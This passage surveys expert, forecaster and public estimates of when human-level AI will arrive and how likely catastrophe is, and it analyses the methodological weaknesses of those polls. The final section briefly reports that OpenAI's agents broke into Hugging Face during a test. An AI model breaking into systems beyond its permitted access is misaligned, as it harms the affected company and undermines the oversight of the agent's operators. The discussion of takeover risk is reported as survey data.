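| Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

The respondents' median estimate varied by fifteen years depending on the milestone, and they disagreed about which milestones would come first. One thought that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would also have to fake human weaknesses. Another pointed out that better language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as a child. The meaning of "Turing test" was also unclear. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, when respondents asked about it, the organisers told them to imagine a one-hour test, because a chatbot might trick the judges in five minutes.

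Kurzweil and Moravec had based their dates on hardware, but many AGI-09 participants thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion a year in funding, participants changed their dates by only a few years. Some thought so much money would slow the field by turning researchers into administrators.

The survey's questions about the outcome covered only harm, with a separate question for each of three possible builders of the first machine to pass the Turing test: an open-source project, the US military and a private company. Four of the 21 respondents put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60% whoever built it. The others' answers varied widely, and most respondents gave different figures for different builders. Some feared the machine itself, and others feared the people who would control it.

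*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) concluded that people should seriously consider the possibility of human-level AI in the near term, a reasonable claim from 21 answers. The magazine version also said that the results broadly agreed with Klein's and with the AI@50 vote, but 82% of the AI@50 voters chose "more than 50 years" or "never", so it is hard to see how the results agree with that vote.

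Goertzel and the writer James Barrat polled a later conference, AGI-11, by email. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that 60 of the more than 200 registrants replied. Using whatever definition of AGI they liked, nearly half expected it before 2030 and nearly 90% before 2100. About 85% agreed AGI would be a net positive for humankind. That question allowed only "true" or "false", so someone who saw a 60% chance of a wonderful future and a 40% chance of extinction could honestly have answered "true".

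Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute held the Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford in January 2011 for philosophers, cognitive scientists, computer scientists and others. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2011) reports 35 responses from attendees, a response rate of about 41%. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median estimates were a 10% chance of such a machine by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. The middle half of answers for the 50% date ran from 2040 to 2080.

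Two of the 35 respondents thought it would never happen, and three more put its total probability between 50% and 90%, so none of the five could name a year by which they thought it 90% likely. If the published median of 2150 leaves them out, counting their answers as later than any date would move the median to between 2150 and 2250.

Respondents also divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The two extremes received the most weight because many individuals gave high probabilities to both, rather than because the conference was split between a hopeful camp and a frightened one. Neither the WTA's questions nor the AGI-11 poll could have recorded this combination in one person's answers.

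The survey also found that people whose 10% year was later gave more weight to a neutral outcome, with a correlation of 0.8. That is very strong, but a few unusually late dates can produce such a figure in a sample of 35.

The median respondent gave IBM's computer Watson a 64.5% chance of beating two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* within weeks of the poll. Watson won, but a single result is not enough to judge whether respondents were well calibrated. When asked what milestone would mean human-level AI was less than five years away, many named a working emulation of an animal's brain, such as a mouse's, a dog's or a monkey's. Like Kurzweil, they were probably wrong about how progress would happen, even if their dates turn out to be right.

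### One questionnaire, four groups

Differences between these polls could come from the people or from the questions. Müller and Bostrom removed differences in the questions by sending the same questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. The first group had attended two linked conferences on general AI and its impacts in Oxford in December 2012. The second had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many were sceptical of grand claims. The third was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and the fourth was the hundred most-cited living authors in AI.

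Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have put some people off. Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The years below are medians.

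| Group | Invited | Replied | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The general-AI group gave the earliest 50% year, but only by eight to ten years. Its median was 28 years away, slightly beyond the 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala had found common in published predictions. The 10% years were almost the same in every group. They have all now passed, but that doesn't count against the forecasts, because the typical respondent thought there was a 90% chance that HLMI would not exist by then.

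Sources often misreport the figures for the most-cited authors. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives them as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the figures for all four groups combined, possibly because someone copied the wrong row. The mistake makes the most-cited authors look as optimistic as attendees of the general-AI conferences. The same page gives the philosophy conference's response rate as 43%, but 43 is the number of people who replied.

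These medians exclude anyone who ticked "never". Seven people did so for the 50% year, too few to change the median much, but 28 did so for the 90% year. Counting those 28 as later than any date moves the 90% median to about the 60th percentile of the years given, some time after 2075.

The groups differed much more about what would follow HLMI. The next table shows the median probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of HLMI, and the mean probability of each long-run outcome for humanity. Some columns do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

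| | General AI conferences | Philosophy and theory | Greek association | Most-cited authors | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within 2 years | 15% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years | 90% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 75% |
| Extremely good | 28% | 17% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 24% | 30% | 40% | 28% |
| More or less neutral | 12% | 23% | 20% | 19% | 17% |
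| On balance bad | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 24% | 18% | 6% | 8% | 18% |

The general-AI group was nearly certain that superintelligence would follow within a generation, while the most-cited authors gave it even odds. The general-AI group also gave higher probabilities to both an extremely good outcome and existential catastrophe, with catastrophe three times as likely as the most-cited authors thought. It assigned more than half of its total probability to these two outcomes, compared with 28% for the most-cited authors.

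The philosophy conference is the exception. Its members were close to the two technical groups on when HLMI would arrive and how fast things would move afterwards, but closer to the general-AI group on catastrophe. This suggests that people can worry about AI without expecting it soon. Both conference groups had attended events that Müller or Bostrom organised, where the risks of AI were more likely to be a familiar subject.

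The outcome figures are means, so a few very worried people can shift them a lot. If two of the 29 most-cited authors had put the chance of catastrophe at 100% and the rest at 1%, the mean would be about 8%.

Müller and Bostrom summarised the poll as showing that experts saw about a one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The precise figure is 31%, and it depends on who replied. People from the general-AI conferences made up only 20% of those invited but gave 42% of the answers. Weighting each group by the number invited lowers the figure to about 25%. The most-cited authors alone gave 21%.

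The groups also disagreed about which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. In the general-AI group, 46% included whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain in software, among their choices, while none of the most-cited authors did. Yet Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches respondents chose and the dates they gave.

### Kruel's interviews

Starting in 2011, Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong, emailed experts individually to find out what they thought of the risks that the Singularity Institute had been describing, and interviewed 37 of them. About half worked on general AI. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives their median years for AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming as 2025 (10% chance), 2035 (50%) and 2070 (90%).

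These 50% dates are earlier than those any group gave Müller and Bostrom, but the milestone was also easier to reach. An AI could be excellent at those four subjects and still be unable to do most human jobs. Kruel asked people to assume favourable political and economic conditions, and he varied the wording between interviews. The AI Impacts medians also exclude interviewees who did not give a full set of numbers, and people who think "human-level AI" is a confused idea are presumably the least willing to give dates for it.

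Kruel's other questions covered separate steps of the Singularity Institute's argument. He asked how likely badly made AI was to cause a negative or extremely negative Singularity, and how likely a human-level AI was to improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours, days or five years. He also asked whether research on friendly AI needed more support and whether AI was a greater danger than other existential risks, such as nanotechnology. A researcher could accept one step and reject another, for example by expecting rapid self-improvement but believing that the institute was already getting enough money.

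Kruel put the same questions to LessWrong's readers in *Survey: Risks from AI*, and their answers showed that his original question about harm could be read in two ways. One reader gave a 10% chance that somebody would build AGI badly and cause a negative Singularity. But the same reader thought that if AGI was built badly, the chance of a negative Singularity was between 30% and 97%, depending on what counted as AGI. Readers also disagreed about the facts. Their estimates of the chance that AI would improve itself to superhuman level within a few years ranged from under 10% to about 90%.

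### Prague, 2018

By 2018 large companies were investing heavily in AI, and the general-AI conferences had grown. *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018* (Rosa, 2018) reports that more than 500 people came to the conference in Prague that August. The programme combined three established conferences with a series of talks for a wider audience. Marek Rosa's company GoodAI organised the event, and it polled the audience jointly with Goertzel's company SingularityNET. Both companies were trying to build general AI.

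Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018) reported that nearly 40% of respondents expected AGI within five to ten years, 28% within two decades and 2% never. Robitzski's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018) gave the first figure as 37% "within 10 years". If the answers did not overlap, about two-thirds expected AGI by 2038 and the median fell between 2028 and 2038. Neither account gives the remaining third's answers or the number of respondents. GoodAI's *Shaping a global survey on AGI* (2018) calls the poll a "practice survey", which is a better description than the headlines about what experts believed.

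The poll asked which threats people needed to deal with as AGI emerged. Military applications came first with 59%, followed by surveillance with 39%. Both are things people might do with AI. The published results do not include estimates of the chance of a catastrophe or of a good outcome overall.

Speakers at the conference disagreed more than the poll suggests. Goertzel thought human-level AI was less than ten years away and joked that it would arrive on 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday. Tomas Mikolov, a researcher at Facebook, guessed fifty years. Kenneth Stanley of Uber's AI laboratory said between 20 and 2,000 years. Irakli Beridze, who headed a United Nations centre on AI and robotics, warned that AGI might never exist.

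Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, ran a much better survey at the same conference in Prague and at two mainstream AI conferences in Stockholm that summer. They approached people at random, collected 406 email addresses and received 164 completed questionnaires. The paper reports completion rates of 37.5% for the mainstream group and 50.6% for the Prague group. But its counts, 119 of 286 and 45 of 120, give 42% and 37.5%, so the Prague group was probably not more willing to respond.

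The researchers avoided every term associated with AGI and asked when AI would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid for. The median respondent saw a 50% chance that AI systems could together do half of those tasks within 10 years, and that a single broadly capable system could do 99% of them within 50 years. The second forecast is far later than the Prague poll's dates, partly because the task is much harder. AI Impacts lists it as 2074, a date calculated by fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves.

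Gruetzemacher and colleagues then compared the two groups while allowing for job, region and sex. They used the logarithm of each person's 50% forecast, *F*, so the effect of attending the Prague conference multiplies the expected wait. For the system that can do 99% of tasks, the coefficient was −0.774. If the logarithms are natural ones, then

*F*(Prague) / *F*(Stockholm) = e^−0.774 ≈ 0.46

Someone in Prague therefore expected to wait a little under half as long as a similar person in Stockholm, for example 28 years instead of 60. For AI systems that can together do half of all tasks, the expected wait in Prague was about 69% as long, and that difference could more easily be due to chance. The two groups disagreed most about the most general AI. The Prague group was also more confident, since the years it gave for a 10% and a 90% chance were closer together.

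Even so, all of these characteristics together explained only 6% to 16% of the variation in the 50% forecasts. Average forecasts differed between conferences, but the conference a person attended is a poor guide to the date that person gave. The analysis also omits people who thought a scenario would never happen. Fifteen of the 164 gave at least one such answer, by naming a wait of more than 5,000 years.

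### Who attends and who replies

If general AI attracts researchers who already expect it soon, its conferences probably attract the most enthusiastic of them. Sam Freed of the University of Sussex wrote in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* that he would not be in the field of human-like AI if he were not strongly optimistic. AI Impacts adds that people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Both effects would make this group's predicted dates too early, but greater knowledge could also explain the earlier dates that Gruetzemacher and colleagues found in Prague.

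The median also excludes the views of people who declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference and a critic of AI for four decades, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. He told them that "any discussion of imminent super–intelligence is misguided" and that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time.

In a hypothetical group of a hundred eminent researchers with the opinions in this table, half of those who expect HLMI by 2050 reply, but only a fifth of the others do.

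| Expected date | Researchers | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 10 | 5 |
| 2050 | 20 | 10 |
| 2080 | 30 | 6 |
| 2120 | 20 | 4 |
| Never | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 29 |

The response rate is 29% and the median reply is 2050, both the same as for the most-cited authors in the real poll. But the median for all one hundred researchers is 2080, so a moderate difference in willingness to reply has made the result thirty years earlier.

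The bias could also run the other way, for instance if researchers who expected rapid progress were too busy to respond. To check, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied, 17 of them most-cited authors, and pressed them by email. Three then replied. The two most-cited authors expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one person from the philosophy conference expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but they acknowledged that three people were too few to be confident. Those three may also differ from the 25 who still did not reply.

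Some sceptics replied, but the questions did not fit their views. Tom Ziemke complained that the questionnaire made sense only to people who believed HLMI was possible, and that two questions required disbelievers to assume it would exist. Mark Bishop doubted that a machine could ever combine so many separate skills, and said that this forced him to answer "never" and "zero" even though he thought machines might match people in particular fields. About thirty respondents ticked the statement that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only seven ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely to exist. At least some of the published dates may therefore come from people who did not believe HLMI would ever exist.

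Non-response matters less for the general-AI conferences, where 72 of 111 people replied. Even if the other 39 had all given later dates than anyone who answered, the median for the whole group would move only to about the 78th percentile of the answers received. No such limit applies to the most-cited authors, because a majority of them (71) did not reply.

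## Surveys of AI researchers, forecasters and the public

There is no single "mainstream opinion" on AI, although people often compare transhumanists with one. AI researchers know the technology, but most have no training in forecasting, while professional forecasters have a record that others can check, but few of them build AI. The public has the least expertise and, in recent polls, expresses a great deal of fear about AI. A transhumanist who expects human-level AI in 2040 would expect it about ten years earlier than the typical forecaster, around the same time as the typical researcher, and much later than the typical American did in 2019.

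### AI researchers since 1972

Donald Michie, an AI pioneer who had worked with Good at Bletchley Park, reported on a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, they split about evenly between expecting human-level machines in 20 years, in 50 years and later still. Those who said 20 years were wrong, and those who said 50 probably were too. Among those who also answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Fear of a takeover was therefore common among computer scientists sixteen years before the first issue of *Extropy*.

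Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have run four much larger surveys since 2016, inviting researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. They count HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's, which required machines only to match a typical person in most professions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported the next two. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Its figures here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The last three columns of the table give median probabilities.

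| Survey | HLMI 50% likely by | All occupations automatable, 50% likely by | Extremely good outcome | Extremely bad outcome | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 20% | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | – | – | 10% |

The date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey, supports this, having found a 50% date of 2060 among machine learning researchers in late 2019. After the 2022 survey by Grace's team, the date moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The team had also widened its survey from two conferences to six publication venues, but respondents from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the old ones, so the wider sample does not explain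 the change.

Researchers forecast dates for 18 narrower milestones in both 2016 and 2023. The forecasts for 15 of them moved later, even though the forecast for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. Someone who estimated the date of HLMI from the tasks that lead up to it would not normally revise the two forecasts in opposite directions, so the researchers may have been reacting to a general impression of rapid progress.

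Averages also hide large disagreements. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reports that in 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Yet more than half of the respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher.

For the fourth survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, or about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. In 2023 the team had checked for bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That makes bias by characteristics such as seniority less likely, but worried researchers may still have been keener to reply than relaxed ones. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers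 also predate nearly two years of rapid progress.

### How the wording moves the date

In the four surveys, researchers' dates for the automation of all occupations were between 56 and 104 years later than their dates for HLMI. The two dates should be similar, because jobs are made up of tasks, and a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job.

Grace's team also varied how people expressed their forecasts. Half of the respondents named the years by which an event would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Each respondent saw only one version. Grace published the simple medians for 2016:

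| What people gave | HLMI (every task) | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until it is 10%, 50% and 90% likely | 15, 40 and 100 years | 50, 90 and 200 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 3% |

Respondents asked to name a year gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance within 40 years, while those asked for a probability within 40 years said 30%. Asking about occupations made a larger difference, lowering the chance given for 20 years from 10% to 0.01%.

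Grace and her colleagues do not know why asking about occupations produces such late dates. The order of the questions may be one reason. Before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. This probably drew their attention to the jobs that are hardest to automate. The HLMI question did not follow these steps, and only it included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

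A third method extrapolates from past progress instead of asking for a date. Researchers estimated how far their own area had come towards human level since they entered it, and Grace's team projected that rate forward. In 2023 the median projection reached human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for all occupations, so it supports the earlier dates. But it assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder than the progress so far.

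Researchers' forecasts still depend on whether they are asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, respondents who named years put HLMI 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers. Almost all of the transhumanist polls asked for a year, so the fairest comparison is with the researchers who named years, whose date was 2040.

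The method of combining answers also affects the forecast date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts first fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. AI Impacts averages the curves and takes the year in which the average reaches 50%, whereas LessWrong published ordinary medians. Suppose that three people put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 90%, 55% and 5%. The average is 50%, so the combined date is 2045. The median of the dates at which each person's forecast reaches 50% would be earlier, because the middle person's forecast passes 50% before 2045.

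### What researchers expect afterwards

Grace's team asked respondents about a modern form of Good's argument, which holds that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they might speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought there was an "even chance" that this argument was broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance that progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. The 2023 figures for machines vastly better than people at every profession were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Most researchers regard an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility, but they expect it to take longer than many singularitarians do.

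Many individual researchers see a real chance of both very good and very bad outcomes. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines simplified this into a claim that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction. A single figure can hardly capture such varied views. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while 48% put it at 10% or more.

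In the fourth survey, the median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, but most of that jump comes from people's preference for round numbers. In 2023 about 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, averaging over three versions of the question, and by December 2024 the share was 51%. Because 5% and 10% are both popular answers, that four-point rise was enough to move the median from one to the other. The mean in the fourth survey was 18%, pulled up by a minority of very worried people. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

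AI researchers appear less concerned about extinction when the question doesn't mention it. Portfolio cites a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main worry, and only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with the 10% median, since a person can take an unlikely disaster seriously and still worry more about disinformation. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought AI-generated falsehoods deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% or fewer for scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals.

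*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so the word needs as much care here as "cataclysmic" did in the WTA's survey.

The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, defining AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. The median therefore falls between 2029 and 2031, even if everyone else expected AGI later or never. That is more than ten years earlier than the median in the fourth AI Impacts survey, but Cybernews used a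 less demanding definition, and a sample of 103 gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The Cybernews respondents were also more inclined to slow AI down. In December 2024, AI Impacts found researchers evenly divided, with 34% most hopeful about faster progress and 34% about slower progress. In October 2026, nearly 40% of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow the most advanced AI and another 16% wanted a temporary pause, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The AI Impacts surveys show that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners well before 2026, though Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, takes the Cybernews results as a sign of that spread. Support for slowing down may be newer, but Cybernews asked a different question of different people, so the size of the change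 is uncertain.

### Forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026.

The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and costs no more than five times as much as the person. Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and the year in which they expected this agreement if it happened. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the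 year 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

These are conditional medians, so they make the panel look more expectant than it is. For an expert with the median answers, the total probability by 2050 is

0.8 × 50% = 40%

The unconditional probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The experts gave a conditional probability of 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation between the two dates gives about 2057. The time a panel might take to agree would push the date later, so this is a cautious forecast, though partly because of what the question requires.

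The panel also estimated how much AI will matter by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI will rank with electricity as a technology of the century, 24% that it will rank with agriculture as a technology of the millennium, and 11% that it will be comparable to the rise of human beings, the top level of the scale. Superforecasters gave the top level 8.5%. Only that level is clearly as large as the break in history that Vinge had in mind.

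Some evidence suggests that the panel's dates are too late. Experts and superforecasters were asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median answers were about three and a half hours. Before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR had published a result of three hours and six minutes. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months of software progress is a limited test of a forecast for mid-century, but it does not support the view that forecasters are too excited.

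Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, expect general AI sooner. Their median forecast moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and her colleagues. In July 2026 the site listed medians of October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. Users choose which questions to answer, so most of these forecasts probably come from people interested in AI.

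Forecasters close to the rationalist community now give the earliest dates. The AI Futures Project, which in 2025 had moved its dates later, titled its November 2026 update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In his response, *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and complained that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Both forecasts are about 2027, so they can be checked within months, unlike most forecasts in the movement's history.

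### The public

In 2019, a survey of US adults found a median forecast of 2026 for human-level machine intelligence. Machine learning researchers surveyed the same year said 2060. By the researchers' usual definition, the public's date will soon prove too early. But the public may have had something simpler in mind, such as a machine that can hold a convincing conversation, and by that standard their forecast was fairly accurate.

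The Forecasting Research Institute's results cast doubt on whether the public generally expects faster progress. On its panel, members of the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2037, while experts said 2030 and superforecasters 2028. The public also expected AI to have a smaller effect on society by 2040. Asking about a specific ability, with a stated measure, may show people's expectations more clearly than asking about "human-level" machines.

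SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought AI was likely to escape human control. The polling firm Public First asked 2,064 adults a similar question for Politico in September 2026. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Forty-eight per cent favoured a pause in development and 31% opposed it.

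The Politico poll followed a week of alarming news about AI, but the Yahoo figures were already high eleven months earlier, so the news cannot be the main reason for the fear. The fear is harder to reconcile with the public's modest expectations of progress. The polls questioned different people, and "somewhat likely" can express vague unease as well as a considered probability. People may also imagine that AI could destroy humanity through weapons or a mistake without being especially intelligent.

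The public is less hopeful about AI than experts are. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the figures were 57.5% for experts, 69.8% for superforecasters and 42% for the public. The expert figures are close, but the institute's public respondents were more hopeful than Pew's, probably because many of them regularly take part in forecasting research.

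### Where transhumanists differ

The table sets these figures beside those for transhumanists and neighbouring groups.

| Group | Asked in | What they dated | Median year | View of a very bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTA members | 2007 | – | – | Almost a third expected "cataclysmic" change by 2040 |
| Terasem respondents | 2012 | – | – | 3.7% chose extinction as their prediction |
| General-AI conferences | 2012–13 | AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | 24% chance (mean) |
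| LessWrong | 2014 | Singularity, if it happens | 2090 | 20% chance that a disaster of any kind kills 90% of people by 2100 |
| LessWrong | 2023 | AGI | 2030 | – |
| LessWrong | 2023 | Singularity | 2040 | – |
| Effective Altruism Forum | 2025 | AI that can do experts' intellectual tasks | 2035 | – |
| Effective Altruism Forum | 2025 | Singularity | 2038.5 | – |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 5% chance (median), 9% (mean) |
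| AI researchers | 2024 | The same | 2042 | 10% chance (median), 18% (mean) |
| Cybernews researchers | 2026 | AI as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029 to 2031 | More than 40% gave at least a 10% chance this century |
| Panel experts | 2026 | AI better than most top professionals at non-physical work, if the panel agrees by 2100 | 2050 | – |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | The same | 2047 | – |
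| Metaculus | 2026 | "First general AI system" | 2032 | – |
| US public | 2019 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2026 | – |
| US public | 2025 | – | – | 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity |

Few of these rows allow a fair comparison. The best evidence on timing is still Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, which both the general-AI group and the most-cited authors answered. The general-AI group's estimate was ten years earlier. The gap was similar in 2023, when LessWrong's median for AGI was 2030 and the AI researchers who named years gave 2040 for HLMI. Part of the 2023 gap must come from the definition of HLMI, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

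Other comparisons are misleading. LessWrong respondents' date of 2090 in 2014 was nearly thirty years later than the researchers' 2061 in 2016, but the LessWrong date was for the Singularity, which many people expect to follow human-level AI. The effective altruists' 2035 is 15 years earlier than the expert panel's 2050, but the panel's date was based on a much stricter test. The WTA and Terasem figures on outcomes are shares of respondents, so they cannot be compared with the probabilities.

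A difference of about ten years is small for these surveys. Asking researchers about occupations instead of tasks shifts the forecast date by more than fifty years, and the forecasts of researchers educated in Asia and North America differed by 44 years.

Transhumanists and groups close to them differ from other respondents more clearly on the size of the change. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the general-AI group gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, while the most-cited authors gave 50%. The AI Impacts respondents of 2023 gave 60% on a similar question. The panel's experts gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as the rise of humanity, but half of the effective altruists who voted in a 2025 poll expected the Singularity before 2040. The 2025 poll's loose definition and self-selected voters probably do not explain all of that gap.

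This may partly explain the differences over the outcome. People who expect a break in history have more reason to take both paradise and extinction seriously than people who expect AI to matter about as much as electricity. The general-AI group did take both seriously, and gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 24%, compared with 9% for AI researchers in 2023 on almost the same scale. The mean of 18% in the fourth AI Impacts survey is closer, but that survey asked directly about extinction. It is unknown whether members of transhumanist organisations are more hopeful than AI researchers, since none of the surveys of those members asked for a probability.

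### Warnings from inside the field, and doubts

Many people inside AI companies have voiced these fears in public since the summer of 2026. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of an article by that news agency, "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. Then OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of gambling with people's lives. The Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger then said there was a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

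Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to make one (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). The safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

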